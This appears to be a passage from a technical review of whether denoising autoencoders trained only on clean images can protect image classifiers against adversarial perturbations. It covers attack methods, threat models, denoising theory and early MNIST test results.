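# Denoising autoencoders trained only on clean images as a defence against unseen adversarial perturbations

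## What the question is and how it is tested

An autoencoder is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs a reconstruction of it. A denoising autoencoder takes in an image with random noise added and is trained to output the image without the noise. *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010) used such networks as layers to build deeper ones. Since 2014 researchers have also asked whether a denoising autoencoder can defend a classifier (a network that assigns labels such as "panda" or "truck") against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image chosen to make the classifier give a wrong answer. In this defence, every incoming image goes through the autoencoder, and the classifier receives only the reconstruction. The autoencoder is trained only on clean images, meaning images from the data set that nobody has altered to cause an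 error, so it sees no adversarial perturbations during training.

### Adversarial perturbations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Some of their tests used MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, one small network had an error rate of 0% under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but 100% under perturbations chosen to cause errors, whose average size was only 0.058 per pixel. Even random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits hard for a person to read, left about half of them correctly classified. The problem remains after a decade of work. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes pairs of images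 that look identical to the human eye but receive different labels.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why a small chosen change to an input can do what a large random one cannot. A unit in a network multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and sums the results. Suppose the weights have average size $m$, and an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. All the shifts then move the sum in the same direction, for a total change of $\epsilon m n$. If the signs of the shifts are random, most of them cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical change is only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the chosen change has 28 times the effect of the random one, and this ratio increases with the number of pixels.

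An attacker with no limits could replace the whole picture, so tests set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make under a stated norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Changing one pixel by 0.5 gives 0.5 under all three norms. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives 78.4 under L1, 2.8 under L2 and 0.1 under L-infinity. An L-infinity budget therefore permits faint changes across the whole image, while an L1 budget favours a few strong ones.

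These norms only roughly approximate what a person would notice. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call norm budgets a highly limited model of real threats. They still defend these budgets, arguing that a system that fails under a small one will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

Two other data sets recur in this research. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs for object recognition, usually sorted into a thousand categories. Budgets differ greatly between data sets. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) allowed L-infinity changes of 0.3 on MNIST but only 8 of 255 brightness levels, about 0.03, on CIFAR-10. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white and stay legible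 under changes that would ruin a photograph. Even on MNIST the budget has a limit, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) warn against evaluating on MNIST alone. Some of the defences they broke had slightly raised the distortion an attacker needed on MNIST, but none forced the attacker to make visible changes to CIFAR-10 images.

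To find a perturbation, attackers borrow the machinery of training. Training scores the classifier's error on an image $x$ with true label $y$ as a number, the loss $L(x, y)$, and adjusts the network's weights to lower it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for every pixel, which direction of change increases the loss. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, moves each pixel by the full budget in that direction:

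$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

This method takes little computation and is often sufficient. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of around 63 to 69% on ImageNet across a wide range of perturbation budgets. But the method is crude, because the gradient at the starting image can be a poor guide to the loss some distance away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method's designers built it for speed and did not claim that it finds the best perturbation.

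Iterated attacks correct for that. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at the new position, and steps again. After each step it applies a projection $\Pi$, which moves any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget back to the edge:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x^t, y))\right)$$

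Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. The choice of attack changes the results considerably. For example, a CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under a one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD with the same budget.

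### The reconstruction model and its training

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder $e$ turns an image into an internal code, a list of numbers, and the decoder $d$ turns the code back into an image, so the reconstruction is $r(x) = d(e(x))$. Training usually minimises the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the reconstruction and the clean image. For an image with $n$ pixel values,

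$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i - r(\tilde{x})_i\right)^2$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is whatever the network received as input. No class labels enter the formula, and neither does the classifier.

The autoencoder $r$ processes each incoming image $x$ before it reaches a classifier $f$, which is not retrained. The prediction is then $f(r(x))$ instead of $f(x)$. This arrangement is usually called purification. Meng and Chen (2017), who proposed *MagNet*, one of the best-known defences of this kind, say the reconstruction model should leave the classifier's answers on clean images unchanged and alter attacked images enough to bring them close to normal ones. These requirements are in tension, because a model that smooths away faint perturbations may also smooth away faint detail that the classifier needs.

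"Trained only on clean images" can describe two different procedures, which papers do not always distinguish. A plain autoencoder receives the unaltered image and learns to reproduce it, so that $\tilde{x} = x$. The easiest way to do this perfectly is to copy every pixel, but an autoencoder that did so would also pass adversarial perturbations to the classifier. Designers usually prevent copying by giving the code fewer dimensions than the image, so the autoencoder removes only what the code cannot hold.

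For a denoising autoencoder, $\tilde{x}$ is a corrupted copy of the clean image. Larochelle's lecture slides, *Denoising autoencoder*, give two common corruptions: setting a random subset of the inputs to zero, and adding Gaussian noise. The loss compares the output with the clean image, so copying the input leaves an error, and the network has to learn which parts of its input belong to the image. Meng and Chen used one name for models trained with and without noise. Their MNIST model was a plain autoencoder, while their CIFAR-10 model was trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.025. The CIFAR-10 network had no layer that shrank the image, so the noise ruled out copying, rather than a narrow code.

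Adversarial training, by contrast, trains the classifier itself on perturbed images with their correct labels, and keeps generating new perturbations against the current version of the network. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that this cut the error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. As controls, they trained the same kind of classifier with two versions of random noise of the same maximum size, and the error rates were still 86.2% and 90.4%. This suggests that random noise may not prepare a system for adversarial perturbations, but it does not settle the question for denoising autoencoders, because these classifiers learned to label noisy images and had no separate stage to remove the noise.

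Adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 architecture of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The network can also fit the training attack too closely. When Mądry's group trained on large one-step perturbations, the networks adapted to those and showed no robustness to PGD. This dependence on the training attack is Meng and Chen's main objection to defences that train on adversarial examples. A model trained only on clean images is not fitted to any particular attack, so it might work against all of them, including ones not yet invented. It can also be placed in front of an existing classifier without changing that classifier.

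### The manifold argument

The usual reason for expecting this defence to work is geometric. An MNIST image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel, and nearly every point in that space looks like static. Meng and Chen say researchers believe that real images lie near a data manifold, a thin region with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Nobody can observe this region directly, so Meng and Chen use the available data sets in its place. The argument depends on the region existing and on a finite training set revealing its shape in enough detail to be useful.

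The next claim is that attacks push images off the manifold, into places where the classifier had no training data and its answers are unreliable. This assumes that the errors an attacker can reach within the budget lie off the manifold and not along it. Meng and Chen make this partly true by definition, because they count an input as adversarial only if it does not occur naturally. Suppose a small change turned one plausible photograph into another that the classifier got wrong. Their definition would exclude this case, but the classifier's user would still have a wrong answer, and a reconstruction model that works as intended would leave the image unaltered.

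The last step of the argument is that a model of the manifold of clean images can move a displaced image back onto it, where the classifier is reliable again. Meng and Chen explicitly assume that there are functions whose output looks close to the input but lies closer to the manifold. Correct classification also requires the image to return to the right part of the manifold. For example, a smudged 4 with its top nearly closed can move closer to the manifold by becoming a tidy 9.

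The same step also assumes that the model behaves well at the points an attacker picks. For a denoising autoencoder, the main concern is the direction of the perturbation rather than its size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves it an L2 distance of about 1.4, and an attack that uses its full budget of 8 brightness levels on every value moves it about 1.7. But training covers random directions, which are mostly harmless to the classifier, while the attacker looks for the rare harmful ones. Theory offers some support for the defence, since the correction that a denoiser learns approximates the score, the gradient of the log-density of the data, which points towards more probable images. This does not establish that the classifier labels more probable images correctly.

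### What the attacker knows

The result of a test depends on which system the attacker computes the perturbation against. In an oblivious attack, the attacker computes a perturbation $\delta$ to raise the loss of the bare classifier $f(x+\delta)$, and the tester checks whether the defended system $f(r(x+\delta))$ gives the right label. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets $f(r(x+\delta))$ from the start. A grey-box attacker is in between, and knows the design of the reconstruction model $r$ and how its owner trained it, but not the trained weights. Such an attacker can train a substitute, attack that, and hope the perturbation carries over. It often does, as Szegedy and colleagues found when perturbations made for one network fooled others with different architectures or training data.

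The names for these attackers vary so much that the same word can mean opposite things. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, complain that threat models are hard to compare because the field has rarely formalised attacker knowledge. The table compares the terms used in *Gradient Similarity* (2018), a paper on detecting attacks, with those used in two works on defences.

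| Attacker | Knowledge of the defence | Carlini and Wagner | *Gradient Similarity* | Meng and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | None; knows the classifier | Zero-knowledge | Grey-box | Black-box |
| Grey-box | Its type, but not its weights | Limited-knowledge | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Adaptive, with full access | Everything | Perfect-knowledge | White-box | White-box |

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, uses "black-box" in another sense, for an attacker who knows little even about the classifier and learns about it by sending queries.

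The meaning of "unseen" depends on the type of attack. In an oblivious attack, the autoencoder was not trained on the perturbations, and the attacker designed them without regard to the autoencoder. Good results then show that the autoencoder can remove perturbations aimed at something else. In a grey-box attack, the training data still contains no such perturbations, but the attacker knows everything about the autoencoder except its exact weights and designs the perturbations against a similar model. In an adaptive attack, the perturbation is unseen because the attacker creates it after the model is finished. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified and restricted only by the threat model. The attacker searches all perturbations within the allowed budget for those this model handles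 worst, so success against many others offers little protection.

Carlini and colleagues give very little weight to tests in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence, treating them as a bare minimum that a defence must pass. They follow a principle from cryptography that a defender should assume the attacker knows the design. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, provided it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system.

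An evaluation labelled "adaptive" can still be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose inventors had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. A reported robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack can lower, unless a proof covers every perturbation in the budget.

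## What theory says a clean-trained model learns

Theory is more general than a test of one denoiser against one attack. It describes what a denoiser would learn if its training on clean images and random noise succeeded completely, and what it would then do to a perturbation it was not trained on. For small perturbations near the training data, this description is fairly precise and partly supports the manifold argument. Further from the data, and for networks trained on a limited number of images, much more depends on the network.

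### The best denoiser outputs an average

Suppose an autoencoder receives a noisy image $y = x + z$, where $x$ is a clean image and $z$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ on every pixel. Many clean images could have led to the same $y$, and the network has to give one output for all of them. Let $m$ be their mean, with each image weighted by its probability given $y$. If the network outputs $c$, its expected squared error is

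$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|x-c\|^2 \mid y\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x-m\|^2 \mid y\right] + \|m-c\|^2$$

The network cannot influence the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when $c = m$. The best denoiser under MSE therefore outputs the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$, the average clean image given the noisy one. If a pixel was black (0) with probability 0.3 and white (1) with probability 0.7, the best output is 0.7, a light grey, even though the clean pixel was either black or white. This is why denoisers trained with MSE blur any detail that the noise has hidden.

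The conditional mean also has an exact link to the score. Let $p_s$ be the density of noisy images, which is the density of clean images blurred by the noise. Tweedie's formula, on which Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, base a purification method, states that

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = y + s^2 \, \nabla \log p_s(y)$$

The blurred density at $y$ is a sum of Gaussian bell curves centred on the clean images. The gradient of a bell curve centred on $x$ is the curve multiplied by $(x-y)/s^2$. Summing these gradients gives $\nabla p_s(y) = p_s(y)\,(\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] - y)/s^2$, and dividing by $p_s(y)$ and rearranging gives the formula. The correction that an ideal denoiser makes, $r(y) - y$, is therefore the score of the blurred density multiplied by the noise variance, although the network is never given a density during training.

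Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what happens as the noise becomes small. The blurred density then approaches the density $p$ of the clean images, and

$$r(x) = x + s^2 \, \nabla \log p(x) + o(s^2)$$

where $o(s^2)$ stands for a remainder that shrinks faster than $s^2$. The result holds for any network flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss.

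### Why changes off the manifold shrink

The defence depends on how the denoiser's output $r(x)$ changes when an attacker changes the input $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, $r(x+\delta) \approx r(x) + J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel. If $J$ multiplies some direction by 0.1, the denoiser removes 90% of any small perturbation in that direction.

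Training noise acts on the network through the same Jacobian. With small noise, $r(x+z) \approx r(x) + Jz$. Alain and Bengio insert this into the squared error and average over the noise. The cross terms cancel, because the noise is as often positive as negative, and the loss becomes approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|r(x)-x\|^2 + s^2\,\|J\|_F^2\right]$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries of $J$. The first term is the reconstruction error on clean images, which is zero if the network copies its input. The second penalises any response to a change in the input, and is zero if the network gives the same output for everything. A plain autoencoder has only the first term.

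Consider a single direction in which clean images vary around their mean with variance $v$, and suppose the network multiplies deviations from the mean by a factor $a$. The two terms are then $(1-a)^2 v$ and $s^2a^2$, and their sum is smallest when

$$a = \frac{v}{v+s^2}$$

If clean images vary a lot in this direction compared with the noise, $a$ is close to 1 and changes pass through almost unaltered, but as that variation shrinks, $a$ falls towards 0 and the network removes more of the change.

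For data of any shape, Alain and Bengio prove that the function minimising this loss has the Jacobian

$$J = I + s^2\,\nabla^2 \log p(x) + o(s^2)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every change as it is, and $\nabla^2 \log p$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the log-density curves. Along the data manifold the density changes slowly, so the curvature is near zero and the factor is near 1. At right angles to the manifold the density falls steeply on both sides. The curvature there is strongly negative and brings the factor below 1. The manifold argument needs exactly this behaviour, and it arises here from random noise alone.

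### A worked example

A simple example has data with two coordinates instead of thousands of pixels. Both are Gaussian with mean 0, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 0.01, so the data form a long, thin cloud around a line. The training noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its variance is 0.01. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a closed form for the optimal denoiser for Gaussian data in any number of dimensions. In this example, the denoiser multiplies the first coordinate by $1/1.01 \approx 0.99$ and the second by $0.01/0.02 = 0.5$.

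The table compares this denoiser with the identity map, which copies its input, and with a bottleneck whose code holds a single number. The best single number to keep is the first coordinate, so the bottleneck sets the second to zero. An attacker adds 0.2 in one direction or the other. Each error is the expected squared error, summed over both coordinates.

| Map | Left of 0.2, thin direction | Left of 0.2, long direction | Error on clean inputs | Error on noisy inputs |
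|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Optimal denoiser | 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.0026 | 0.0149 |
| One-number bottleneck | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Ranking the maps by reconstruction error on clean inputs gives the reverse of the order a defender wants. The identity has no error but removes none of the thin-direction perturbation, while the bottleneck has the largest error and removes all of it. Error on noisy inputs is a better guide because it ranks the optimal denoiser ahead of the identity, but it gives the identity and the bottleneck the same score despite their opposite effects on the perturbation.

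Halving a perturbation may or may not be enough to restore the correct answer. Suppose a classifier adds the first coordinate to eight times the second and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Its strong dependence on the thin direction does little harm on clean data. The clean point (1, 0) has a total of 1, and an attack that subtracts 0.2 from the second coordinate lowers it to −0.6. The optimal denoiser raises the total to 0.19, which restores the correct answer. For the clean point (0.5, 0), which is closer to the boundary, the total after the same attack and denoising is −0.3, so the answer is still wrong. The bottleneck corrects both points because it removes the second coordinate. If the class depended on that coordinate, however, the bottleneck would remove the class information along with the perturbation.

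A denoiser trained with more noise removes more of the perturbation. When the training noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, only 0.02 of the original 0.2 perturbation in the thin direction survives, but the error on clean inputs rises nearly sixfold, to about 0.015, mostly because the denoiser also removes real variation. With a standard deviation of 0.03, 0.18 of the perturbation survives.

The example also shows that the small-noise formula can be inaccurate. For the thin direction at the original noise level, it gives a factor of $1 - 0.01/0.01 = 0$, but the true factor is 0.5. The formula becomes accurate when the noise is small compared with the thickness of the data, for instance at a standard deviation of 0.03, but the denoiser then removes very little and is a weak defence. Tweedie's formula holds at every noise level, but it describes the blurred density, which has lost some of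 the detail in the clean images.

In the long direction, nearly all of the perturbation remains in all three cases. This is not a flaw in the maps, because a point shifted by 0.2 along the line is as plausible as the original point.

### Do attacks leave the manifold?

How much this matters depends on the direction in which real attacks move an image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured that direction on images whose manifold they knew exactly. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. They then attacked a classifier with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and, for each attacked image, searched the permitted transformations of the same letter for the closest match. The search nearly always returned the original image, so the attack had moved the image away from the manifold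 almost at a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, where they had to approximate the manifold by a flat patch through the 50 nearest images.

This fits the manifold argument, but a random perturbation would give nearly the same measurement. With the font and letter fixed, an image can vary in only six ways within a 784-dimensional space. A random vector has only about 9% of its length in any six dimensions, so it is also almost perpendicular to the manifold. The result shows that attacks are not concentrated in directions along the manifold, but leaves open whether a denoiser will shrink an attack enough.

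Stutz and colleagues also looked for errors on the manifold itself. They trained a generative model for each class to turn a short code into an image, then perturbed the code instead of the pixels. Such errors exist but were significantly harder to find. One attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. By definition the true class must stay the same, so these are real mistakes by the classifier. The manifolds for real images were only approximate, and most of the resulting images of faces were not very realistic.

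Stutz and colleagues regard these on-manifold errors as ordinary failures to generalise. As they increased the classifier's training set from 250 images towards 40,000, its test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. Removing noise and improving the classifier therefore address different errors, and a defence may need both.

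### Where training gave no examples

The results so far assume what Alain and Bengio call a perfect world, with unlimited data, a network that can represent any function, and training that finds the exact minimum. They are also local. The noise level below which the small-noise formula holds can differ from one image to another. Training also has almost no influence on the network's output in regions that noisy images rarely reach, because those regions contribute almost nothing to the loss.

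Alain and Bengio trained a denoising autoencoder on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane, with noise of standard deviation 0.01, and drew the correction $r(x) - x$ as an arrow at each location. The arrows pointed towards the nearest part of the spiral and shrank to almost nothing on it, as the theory predicts. But results varied with the starting weights and the random noise, and they chose the two most visually appealing from several training runs. The drawings therefore show that a network can learn the right corrections, but not how reliably it does so.

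In another of their drawings, the arrows were correct close to the spiral but, in their words, "out of control" further out, because the training noise had been so small that hardly any examples landed there. Such a field can contain a spurious maximum, a point away from the data towards which the arrows lead, as if the density had a peak there. Too little network capacity, or training that stopped at a poor solution, can also cause this. Alain and Bengio report that enough examples with sufficiently large noise typically fix the problem. With too much noise, however, the network learns the density without its finer details. Someone building a defence has to choose a noise level between these two failures without knowing how large an attacker's perturbations will be.

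The spiral example also showed that an improbable input can have a low reconstruction error. Halfway between two arms of the spiral, the arrows shrank to nothing again. They pointed to the nearer arm on each side of the midline, so they had to pass through zero where they changed direction.

An ideal denoiser can leave an improbable input unchanged and amplify small perturbations, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the clean value is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The conditional mean is then $\tanh(4y)$. An input of 0 comes out as 0, although 0 is the least probable value between the two peaks. Its reconstruction error is zero, so a detector that flags large reconstruction errors would not flag it. Inputs of 0.1 and −0.1 come out as 0.38 and −0.38, so the denoiser turns a difference of 0.2 into one of 0.76. This agrees with the Jacobian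 formula, which gives a factor above 1 where the log-density curves upwards, as it does between the two peaks. If the peaks belong to different classes, an ideal denoiser makes the decision between them more abrupt.

Hoang and colleagues raise a related objection to purifiers that simply follow the score until it vanishes. Such a purifier can stop at a saddle point, where the density peaks in some directions and dips in others, or at a false zero that comes from errors in the learned score. Their alternative is to add fresh noise to a candidate image many times and measure the average reconstruction error. With $d$ pixel values, and after division by $s^2$, this average is approximately

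$$d + s^2\left(\|\nabla \log p\|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 \log p\right)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the curvatures in all directions. That sum is negative at a peak and positive at a trough, so the measure separates two places that a single reconstruction cannot tell apart. In the example with two values, noise added at 0 would throw the output far to one side or the other and produce a large error. The measure still depends on the learned score, and errors in that score can create false minima of their own.

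### What finite data and real networks change

With a finite training set, perfect training has an odd result. The loss then treats the training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ as the only images in existence. Dodson and colleagues give the best denoiser in this case:

$$r(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|y-x_i\|^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

A denoising autoencoder that fully minimised its training loss would output a weighted average of training images, and at low noise nearly all the weight would go to the image nearest the input. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and two training images at squared distances of 10 and 11 from the input, the nearer one gets $e^{50}$ times the weight of the other. The network would therefore replace every incoming photograph with one from its training set. This would remove most small perturbations, but the classifier would then label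 the training image instead of the input.

Several recent works study when this happens, mostly in diffusion models, which are denoisers trained at many noise levels. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a rapid fall in memorisation, from nearly all outputs to nearly none, as the data set grows relative to the model. *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) measures the change in two networks. When the training set grew from 512 to 1,024 images, the share of generated images that were new rose from 34% to 100% for the smaller network and from 17% to 84% for the larger. Part of this effect arises because each network had a fixed training budget and so went over the smaller sets many more times.

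The same contrast appears on CIFAR-10. Dodson and colleagues trained one diffusion model on 50,000 images and another on 1,000. They counted a generated image as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. By this measure, 92.2% of the second model's images were memorised and none of the first model's were. The memorisation came from the middle of the noise range, since using the first model's denoiser at those levels alone reduced the second model's memorisation rate to zero. At very low noise, even the model trained on 1,000 images returned almost no memorised images when it denoised test images in a single step. Purifiers like MagNet, which are trained with faint noise and run once, are therefore unlikely to fail by memorising if their networks behave the same way.

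The explanation for this is less reassuring for a defence. In a high-dimensional space, Gaussian noise has almost the same length every time, so the noisy copies of an image lie in a thin shell around it. At the noise level of MagNet's CIFAR-10 model, the bound that Dodson and colleagues use puts more than 98% of the noisy copies at an L2 distance between 1.33 and 1.44 from the clean image. The clean image and any version of it with a perturbation of L2 norm 0.5 both lie inside this shell, in a region from which the network practically never received inputs during training.

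When the noise is small enough for the shells not to overlap, Dodson and colleagues prove that infinitely many functions minimise the training loss. These functions agree inside the shells but can take any values outside them. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) also distinguishes the narrow shells, where the network follows the best denoiser for the finite training set, from the space outside, where it extrapolates and departs from that denoiser. How a low-noise denoiser changes an unfamiliar photograph, with or without an adversarial perturbation, therefore depends on the network's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to learn some functions over others.

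This bias also keeps denoisers from memorising. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that an infinitely expressive model would only memorise, so the unlimited capacity that classical theory assumes would be harmful with finite data. However, *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows in its simplified setting that a denoiser with arbitrarily many parameters can still generalise. It tries to predict whether a model will memorise or generalise by comparing the training losses of two simple stand-in models, one that memorises and one that generalises.

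For images, Dodson and colleagues suggest that the useful bias is locality. At low noise, each output pixel depends mainly on a small patch of the input around it. Even a modest data set contains many such patches, which give the network plenty of examples of edges and textures. If this is right, a low-noise denoiser has learned what small patches look like rather than whole trucks or birds. It should then remove perturbations that look wrong within a small patch, but could miss those made of locally plausible edges and textures. This is an inference from how the networks treat random noise, and none of this theory covers perturbations that an attacker chooses.

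### Copying and memorising in plain autoencoders

A plain autoencoder has no noise to discourage it from copying its input, so its behaviour depends even more on its architecture. Copying is optimal when data is unlimited and the code is wide enough, but a very large network trained on few images can also reach zero training error by learning many other functions.

*Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2018) studies which of these solutions training tends to find. In its simplest case, a single-layer linear network whose weights start at zero learns to project every input onto the span of the training images, the set of all their weighted sums. With 100 training images of 784 pixels, the span has at most 100 dimensions, and the network removes the part of a perturbation that lies outside it. This protection disappears once the data set grows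 enough for the training images to span the whole space, because the only linear map that then reproduces them all is the identity.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a seven-layer autoencoder on 100 MNIST digits and then repeatedly fed its output back in as input. Almost all the test digits turned into training digits. A 14-layer network trained on 20 digits produced training digits in a single pass, whatever image it received. Wider and deeper networks pulled inputs more strongly towards the training images, even though greater capacity should allow more varied solutions. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, also memorised training images when they had enough layers, but shallow linear ones did not.

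*Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2019) extends this to 2,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 black-and-white CIFAR-10 images. The network stores each image as an attractor, meaning that repeated passes through the network bring nearby inputs back to it. The paper also reports spurious attractors that match no training image, much like the false peaks in the spiral experiment. All these training sets are far smaller than the tens of thousands of images that a defence would normally use. The experiments show that a network with low training error may be copying its input, memorising its training images, or doing any of many things in between.

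A narrow code prevents exact copying only if its size suits the data. *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) examines models whose code size does not suit the data. A variational autoencoder describes each image as a signal, generated from a short random code, plus noise. A purifier should keep the signal and remove the noise. If the code has too many dimensions and the model's noise level is too low, the model treats the noise as part of the signal. The learned manifold then fills nearly the whole space, so an attacked image already lies almost on it, and projection leaves the perturbation in place. In the Gaussian example, this corresponds to a code with two numbers instead of one, which allows the identity map and leaves the full 0.2.

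The usual training objective can favour this mistake. On two synthetic data sets whose true code had one dimension, Yacoby and colleagues found that models with two or three dimensions scored better on the objective. This happens because the method uses a simple Gaussian to approximate the range of codes that could explain an image, and extra dimensions make the approximation fit more easily. On another data set, the models made the opposite error and overestimated the noise variance, at 0.014 and 0.020 instead of 0.01. A purifier with that fault would tend to discard real detail. Yacoby and colleagues support their case against the defence with reasoning and a two-dimensional illustration, but they did not test an attack on an image classifier. Their case applies most directly to variational autoencoders, but building a plain autoencoder also requires a guess at the size of the code, and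 training a denoising autoencoder requires a guess at the noise level.

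## Tests with attacks that ignore the reconstruction model

An oblivious attack, which is computed against the classifier without the denoiser, is the simplest way to measure how much of a perturbation a denoiser removes. It is also convenient for comparing denoisers, because the same attacked images can be used to test each one.

### Gaussian noise on handwritten digits

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, ran such a test on MNIST, a year after Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial perturbations. They attacked four classifiers: two small fully connected networks, one network based on an autoencoder, and one convolutional network. On clean test images these made between 0.9% and 2.0% errors. For each image $x$, the attack looked for the perturbation $r$ that minimises

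$$c\,\|r\|_2 + L(x+r,\, l)$$

where $l$ is a wrong label picked by the attacker, and $L$ is small when the classifier answers $l$. The constant $c$ sets how much the attack cares about keeping the perturbation small. Gu and Rigazio tuned it for each classifier, so that the perturbations were as small as possible while still causing errors on more than 99% of the images. The average distortion came out between 0.084 and 0.098 per pixel. Their formula defines this as a mean squared change, but a mean square of that size would make the perturbation nearly as strong as the digit itself, so the figures are almost certainly root mean squares.

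They tried simple repairs first. A light Gaussian blur lowered the error rate from about 100% to between 43.5% and 68.3%, which suggests that much of the perturbation is fine pixel-to-pixel variation. They then trained an autoencoder to turn attacked images back into the originals and to return clean images unchanged. Finally, they trained a denoising autoencoder using only clean images with Gaussian noise added. The table gives error rates on attacked test images, in percent.

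| Classifier | No defence | Light blur | Autoencoder trained on attacks against this classifier | Autoencoder trained on attacks against another classifier | Denoiser, noise 0.1 | Denoiser, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 99.9 | 43.5 | 2.3 | 2.3–5.2 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 99.9 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 2.2–5.4 | 4.9 | 10.6 |
| Autoencoder-based | 99.6 | 68.3 | 2.7 | 3.5–9.2 | 11.5 | 16.3 |
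| Convolutional | 100 | 53.8 | 2.6 | 7.6–8.3 | 9.1 | 15.3 |

The denoiser with noise of 0.1 removed most of the errors without being trained on any attacks. It still left two to four times as many errors as the autoencoder trained on attacks against the same classifier. Autoencoders trained on attacks against a different classifier are a fairer comparison, since a defender rarely knows the attack in advance. The gap between these and the denoiser is much smaller, only about one percentage point for the convolutional network.

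Two features of the test helped the denoiser. First, it was trained on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is about as strong as the attack in root-mean-square size per pixel. When the training noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, error rates were five or six points higher. This fits the theory that heavy training noise makes a denoiser discard real detail, but Gu and Rigazio report no error rates on clean images for the denoisers, so the cause is uncertain. Second, the attack made its perturbations barely larger than needed to cause an error, so many attacked images must have lain just beyond the decision boundary, where removing part of the perturbation is enough to restore the right answer.

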